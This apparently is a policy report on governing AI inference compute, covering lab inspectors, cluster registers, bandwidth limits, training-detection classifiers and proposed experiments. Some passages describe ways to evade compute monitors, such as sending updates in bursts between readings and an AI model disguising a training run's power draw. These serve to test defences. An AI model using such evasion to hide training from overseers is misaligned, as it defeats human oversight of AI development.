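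These controls are easiest to enforce when something identifiable crosses a border, such as a shipment of chips or a contract to deploy a model. They do little about a laboratory that does all its research and training in its own country.

### Inspectors inside laboratories

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China send inspectors into each other's AI companies. The inspectors would work beside the staff and have read-only access to code, internal messages, experiment logs and records of chip use. They could question employees and use AI systems to search the records for violations.

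This is the only option that directly addresses the purpose of internal research. Inspectors could find the jobs using the most compute and ask whether those jobs were being used to develop more capable models. They could also monitor how much compute the company allotted to internal inference, limit how long agents worked without supervision, and prevent agents from starting training runs. For rollouts, inspectors should be able to tell from the logs at either end where the weights came from and where the generated text went. They would need access to both sites, or at least to the company's records of both.

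Choussat and Khoja argue that this approach requires no new technology, because companies already keep most of the necessary records. It avoids many of the unsolved problems with taps and sensors, but not the problem of hidden sites. To find these, they would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with declared sites, and check satellite images and electricity use. They also suggest that inspectors could confirm that an owner had modified a site to run only inference. This would still depend on hardware limits that engineers have tested only on a small scale.

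The strongest objection is that foreign inspectors would learn trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that governments can already steal most of them through spies, cyberattacks and staff who change jobs. That reply seems too quick, because stealing some secrets at some risk is very different from having permanent permission to read a company's code. Companies would probably resist granting that permission strongly. A national inspectorate would avoid much of this problem, though it could not reassure a foreign rival.

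Support for slowing AI has grown, but it is not yet support for this plan. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, but their endorsements did not commit them to admitting Chinese inspectors.

Ordinary users would bear little of the burden. An agreement could bar inspectors from reading their conversations, because the main concern is what the company does with its own models.

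### The three cases compared

| Rule | Public service | Internal research | Rollouts for a trainer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule for inference, EU training threshold of 10^25 | Model not covered | Model not covered | Model crosses the threshold within three days |
| Training threshold of 10^24 | Model covered | Model covered, but duties may wait for release | Model covered from the start |
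| Tests with a large inference budget | Work well | Work only if required before internal use | Test the result, not the site |
| Duties on companies spending over $1 billion on R&D | Cover the laboratory, but not a company that only hosts models | Cover the laboratory | Cover the laboratory |
| Cloud records | Show the customer and amount of compute | Show heavy inference, but not its purpose | Show heavy inference, and perhaps regular weight transfers |
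| Register of clusters | Lists the site | Lists the site | Lists the site |
| Cap on clusters | Reduces service | Reduces research only if the owner gives it fewer chips | Reduces rollouts only if the owner gives them fewer chips |
| MIRI's draft | Permitted under monitoring | Running the model permitted, much of the research banned | Banned after one to four hours |
| Chip and remote-access controls | Can restrict foreign customers | Little effect on domestic work | Can apply if chips or weights cross a border |
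| Inspectors in laboratories | Can check it, but add least here | Can examine the purpose | Can trace the rollouts, with access to both ends |

The three-day figure in the first row assumes that the EU counts rollouts toward the training total, as the Commission's general rule implies, and that the site runs at 30 percent of its 16-bit peak.

For a single government acting now, company duties look like the best starting point. They cover a large laboratory in all three cases, use existing financial records and leave ordinary users alone. A register of large clusters would show officials where to look, and capability tests before extensive internal use would be more useful to them than a training total. To find rollouts, officials would also need to require reports on where a site's weights come from and where its output goes, since neither spending nor cluster size reveals this.

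A company that only hosts open models would still face few duties under this combination of rules, because it does no research and has trained no models. The register would list its site, and cloud records could identify its largest customers. If one of those customers rented enough capacity to run thousands of agents, the host might be the only company able to notice.

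## Deciding which research to do next

Governments could introduce company duties, registers and capability tests using records that companies already keep. Stricter rules, such as a ban on training that still permits inference, depend on methods that researchers have tested only on a few chips or in simulations. Several groups have listed the research they think is needed, and many of their questions now have partial answers.

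### The questions from 2024

In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024, revised 2025), Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues list the field's unsolved technical problems. They want rules to cover only the hardware that matters for powerful AI, which is hard if officials base the rules on the wrong chip property. Nvidia's A800, for example, complied with the October 2022 American export controls but could still do complex AI work.

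Five of their example questions and one wider problem apply directly to inference clusters.

| Question | Main work since | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Which chip properties show fitness for training or inference? | Specifications of Google's TPU 8i and Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX; agent tests by Artificial Analysis | A serious attempt to train a large model on an inference chip |
| How efficiently can many small clusters train a model? | Epoch AI's estimate of the loss from using separate groups of chips | Tests with very large models and hundreds of groups |
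| How can outsiders identify decentralised training? | Sarbakysh and Moskvin detected bursts of traffic between two servers | Detecting updates sent at a steady rate |
| Can they detect large runs without invading privacy? | Kimpson, Baker and Graham's site power meter | Recordings from real sites |
| Can they tell training, inference and other work apart? | Classifiers by Rahman and Tajdari, and by Gargiulo and Kulp | Servers with many simultaneous users |
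| Can a classifier withstand deliberate disguise? | The same two studies, and Kimpson's declared-work method | Small fine-tuning updates hidden among inference |

The question about chip properties has received the least direct study. So far, a chip's memory seems to predict how well it runs agents better than its rated arithmetic speed does, but a specification sheet is weak evidence that a site can't train models.

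Reuel and colleagues also asked whether a cloud provider could recognise malicious hacking from high-level data about an inference job. The classifiers in the table sort work only into broad types, and power readings are unlikely to reveal what a model is writing.

### MIRI's programme

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, organises its research questions around four scenarios for advanced AI. One is a coordinated global halt to dangerous development. Much of the team's later work supports that scenario, including the draft treaty and the research on bandwidth limits.

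MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes six papers for an ICML workshop. Three cover methods for verifying chip use, and one examines how far distributed training threatens controls on computing. Another lists nearly thirty mechanisms for checking compliance with restrictions on AI research, which would be relevant to a site running many research agents. The last discusses how governments could lose the option to govern AI by waiting too long.

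Small projects have produced some of this work cheaply. MIRI lists Ruiloba Portilla's study of inference scaling as a fellowship project. *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) gives the fellowship's length as eight weeks and its stipend as $1,200 a week, which comes to $9,600 per researcher before the cost of chips and supervision.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin list five next steps for bandwidth limits, in order of priority:

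1. Repeat the tests on hardware like that in production clusters.
2. Have people try to defeat the limit, and build a version that the operator can't easily falsify.
3. Look for worst cases, including reinforcement learning and LoRA.
4. Test more kinds of training and inference.
5. Find a way to calculate a good limit without running every workload first.

### The RAND and Oxford agendas

Baker and colleagues wrote their 2025 report partly as a research agenda. It left open how to predict the best speed and power use a declared job could achieve, and this problem still has no tested solution. Cankaya proposed using a simulation, but a verifier would need evidence that it is accurate on a real site.

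Harack, Trager and colleagues published their agenda, *Verification for International AI Governance*, through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025. They judged that states could not yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Devices outside the AI chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and deploy, whereas new features inside the chips would take years to spread.

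They name seven research directions, two of which have advanced considerably. The ICML paper's design and Amodo Design's tests have advanced the recording of network traffic, and the rerun methods of Karvonen and colleagues and of Cankaya have advanced the checking of what models did.

A third direction is a neutral data centre where both sides can run sensitive checks. Cankaya's facility on the operator's premises is a more modest version. The other four directions are confidential computing that can resist very sophisticated attacks, inspection and monitoring of data-centre hardware, verification of existing chips, and movable data centres for militaries that want to keep locations secret. These matter most for a treaty between rivals and much less for a domestic regulator.

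Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed that decentralised training would work and lose little efficiency. It is still unclear whether this assumption is too pessimistic at the very low speeds proposed for restricted pods.

### The questions from July 2026

A list of open questions posted online in July 2026 is mostly about how to prove that chips run only inference. It includes a useful target for how much to slow training on monitored chips. If 0.1 percent of the world's AI computing capacity escaped monitoring, slowing training on the rest by much more than a factor of 1,000 would achieve little, because the hidden chips would then do most of the training.

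One of the questions is how well low-communication training works on very large models. The best recent evidence is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 20 groups of chips. The groups exchanged updates every 30 steps, compressed 146-fold from 32-bit numbers. If the same method worked for a model with a trillion parameters, each update would be:

10^12 × 4 bytes / 146 ≈ 27 GB

At ten seconds per step, 30 steps take five minutes. Sending the update would take much longer:

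| Limit for each pod | Time to send one update | Approximate slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes per second | 46 minutes | 9 times |
| 1 megabyte per second | 7.6 hours | 90 times |
| 1 megabit per second | 2.5 days | 730 times |

Only the strictest limit comes close to the target. Covenant-72B is stronger evidence for heavy compression than the fine-tuning experiments that Scher and Thiergart cited, but there is no identical model trained in the usual way to compare it with. A large site would also need far more than 20 groups.

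Another question is how a limit can allow video. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests suggest that generating it is manageable. Receiving it may be a bigger problem, because agents that watch a screen or control a robot need a generous allowance for incoming data, which an operator could use to bring in new weights.

The list also includes the problem of finding properties that rule out training and can be checked without reading the operator's code. In 2026, Reuter and colleagues proposed capping the input, output and computation of every job. A million-token prompt takes up about 2 MB, while the data needed to continue training a model such as Kimi K3 takes up 10 to 20 TB. A cap of a few megabytes would therefore exclude an ordinary training step. Researchers should next test whether an operator could get around the cap by training only a small set of added weights.

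### The framework that was missing

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement on a scale from deployable to speculative. It finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Features built into chips might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

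Its author, Samar Ansari, also found no comprehensive framework for governing inference compute and listed developing one among four research priorities. The others were counting operations on the chip, proving how a model was trained, and sharing control of remote off-switches between countries. Counting operations would help measure an inference site's output but would not show what the operations were for.

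The taxonomy lists two gaps that researchers have partly filled. The first is the lack of published false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. Studies now report some, though from simulations or single chips. The second is the lack of analysis of which bandwidth limits would stop frontier training while permitting legitimate high-performance computing. Scher and Thiergart had already calculated a limit for language models, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested one, but they did not test scientific work such as weather simulation.

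*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a framework for inference published in September, rates 20 mechanisms that apply while a model is running, such as token counts, customer identification, output filters and rate limits. Fifteen already have commercial components in use at major providers. The paper rates 17 of the mechanisms as inadequate and none as adequate against a state-level operator that hosts its own models.

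The ratings involve a good deal of judgement. A second person checked seven of the 20 readiness ratings and agreed with five. Only Ansari rated how well each mechanism resists different adversaries. The evidence comes from four companies that sell access to models, so the framework suits a site that serves the public much better than one used for internal research or rollouts. The framework fills only part of the gap Ansari identified in April.

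Ansari prioritizes giving customers the signed statements that some chips and servers can already produce about what software they are running. The services that sell access to models don't pass these statements on. If they did, an outsider could better check which model produced an answer. Ansari thinks this improvement would take the least work because it needs engineering but no new science.

### The next four experiments

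The experiments below are ordered by how much their results would change what governments could rely on. Published sources give few costs, so the chip cost estimates use $1.70 per H100e per hour, the price implied by OpenAI's spending in 2025. A small research team would probably pay more.

#### Reinforcement learning under a bandwidth limit

Sarbakysh and Moskvin would start with production hardware because it is an easy extension of their work. But they expect similar results there, whereas the outcome for reinforcement learning is hard to predict. If reinforcement learning works under the limit, slow connections alone can't stop declared sites from helping to improve models.

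A team could copy the layout of Chen and colleagues' run on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, in which 64 chips did the training and 192 generated rollouts. It would run four versions for a week each:

- no limit on the generating pods
- a limit of 1 megabyte per second for each pod
- a limit of 1 megabit per second for each pod
- only the 64 training chips, which generate their own rollouts

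The last version shows what a developer with a small hidden cluster could do without help from declared sites. The H100s for all four versions would cost about $240,000.

An update that changed only 1 percent of the weights would be 4.7 GB, and would take 78 minutes to arrive at 1 megabyte per second or over ten hours at 1 megabit per second. With a training step every ten minutes, rollouts under the 1 megabyte per second limit would come from weights about 8 to 16 steps out of date. That is more than the 6 steps at which Xiao and colleagues' much smaller models still trained well. An update covering several steps would probably change more than 1 percent of the weights, and so take longer to arrive.

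The limit fails if either restricted version learns much faster than the 64 chips alone. An agreement would then need reruns or frequent memory wipes as well. The team should repeat the test with LoRA and with agent tasks that last for hours, since both reduce how much data the pods need to receive.

#### Bandwidth limits on production hardware

This experiment would show which limit an agreement could set. It needs at least two racks of current chips running a company's real serving software, with the usual mix of text, images, video and long prompts. A network device outside the operator's control should enforce the limit. The same racks could run scientific simulations to see how much legitimate work the limit would block.

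A separate team would then try to train a model without being caught. It should try sending updates both at a steady rate and in bursts between the monitor's 15-second readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that such bursts could escape their alarm for high speeds, though a hard limit would still slow them.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that the software would take a couple of person-weeks. The team would also need two racks of 72 GB200s each, which would cost about $104,000 for a week. The result would count against the method if ordinary serving needed around 10 megabytes per second for each pod, because limiting pods to that rate would slow the training of a trillion-parameter model by only about nine times, based on the Covenant-72B figures.

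#### Classifiers on live mixed fleets

A cloud provider could test classifiers on several thousand chips of different generations that are serving real customers, using its job records to establish what each chip was doing. For several weeks, researchers would secretly add training runs, including LoRA mixed with inference, on about one chip in 1,000. They should label ordinary experiments separately, because these use much of a laboratory's computing and may resemble neither serving nor a large training run.

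AI systems should design some of the disguises used to test classifiers. In an informal demonstration, Anthropic's Claude Fable trained a small network on one GPU while making the GPU's power draw trace the rough outline of a reclining man. The calculations matched normal training exactly. A classifier tested only on disguises designed by people may therefore look more reliable than it is.

No source gives a cost for this test, but the main obstacle is probably persuading a provider to take part. If the classifier still catches 98.9 percent of training and one chip in 1,000 is training, its false-positive rate must be below about 0.1 percent for at least half of its alarms to be correct. That is roughly a thirtieth of the rate Rahman and Tajdari measured. A rate much higher than 0.1 percent on live servers would count against using the classifier for routine inspections, though it might still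 detect large groups of chips training together.

#### The exchange rate between training and inference

Ansari argues that hardware-based checks become more important as inference becomes a better substitute for training. Measuring the exchange rate between the two would also show whether training thresholds still identify the right models. This measurement comes last because company duties, registers and capability tests are useful whatever the rate is.

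The best design would use models that one developer trained in the same way with 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Researchers would give each model up to 10,000 times its usual running compute, measure that compute in operations instead of tokens, and separate tasks whose answers can be reliably checked from those whose answers can't. They would repeat the test every six months with new models.

At the speeds LMSYS measured, running the tests on DeepSeek-V3 with 25 million tokens for each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $4,000, or several times that if the working records grew long. Training the family would cost about $10.6 million, so it would be better to persuade a developer to release one. Matching Ord's example exactly would require a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, which would cost almost $1 billion.

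At the rates Ruiloba Portilla found, the smallest model would need roughly 250 to 630 times its usual compute to match the largest. If it did so on difficult tasks that have no reliable check, that would be strong evidence against using a training threshold even as a first filter. If its performance levelled off well before that point, legislators would have less reason to lower their thresholds.
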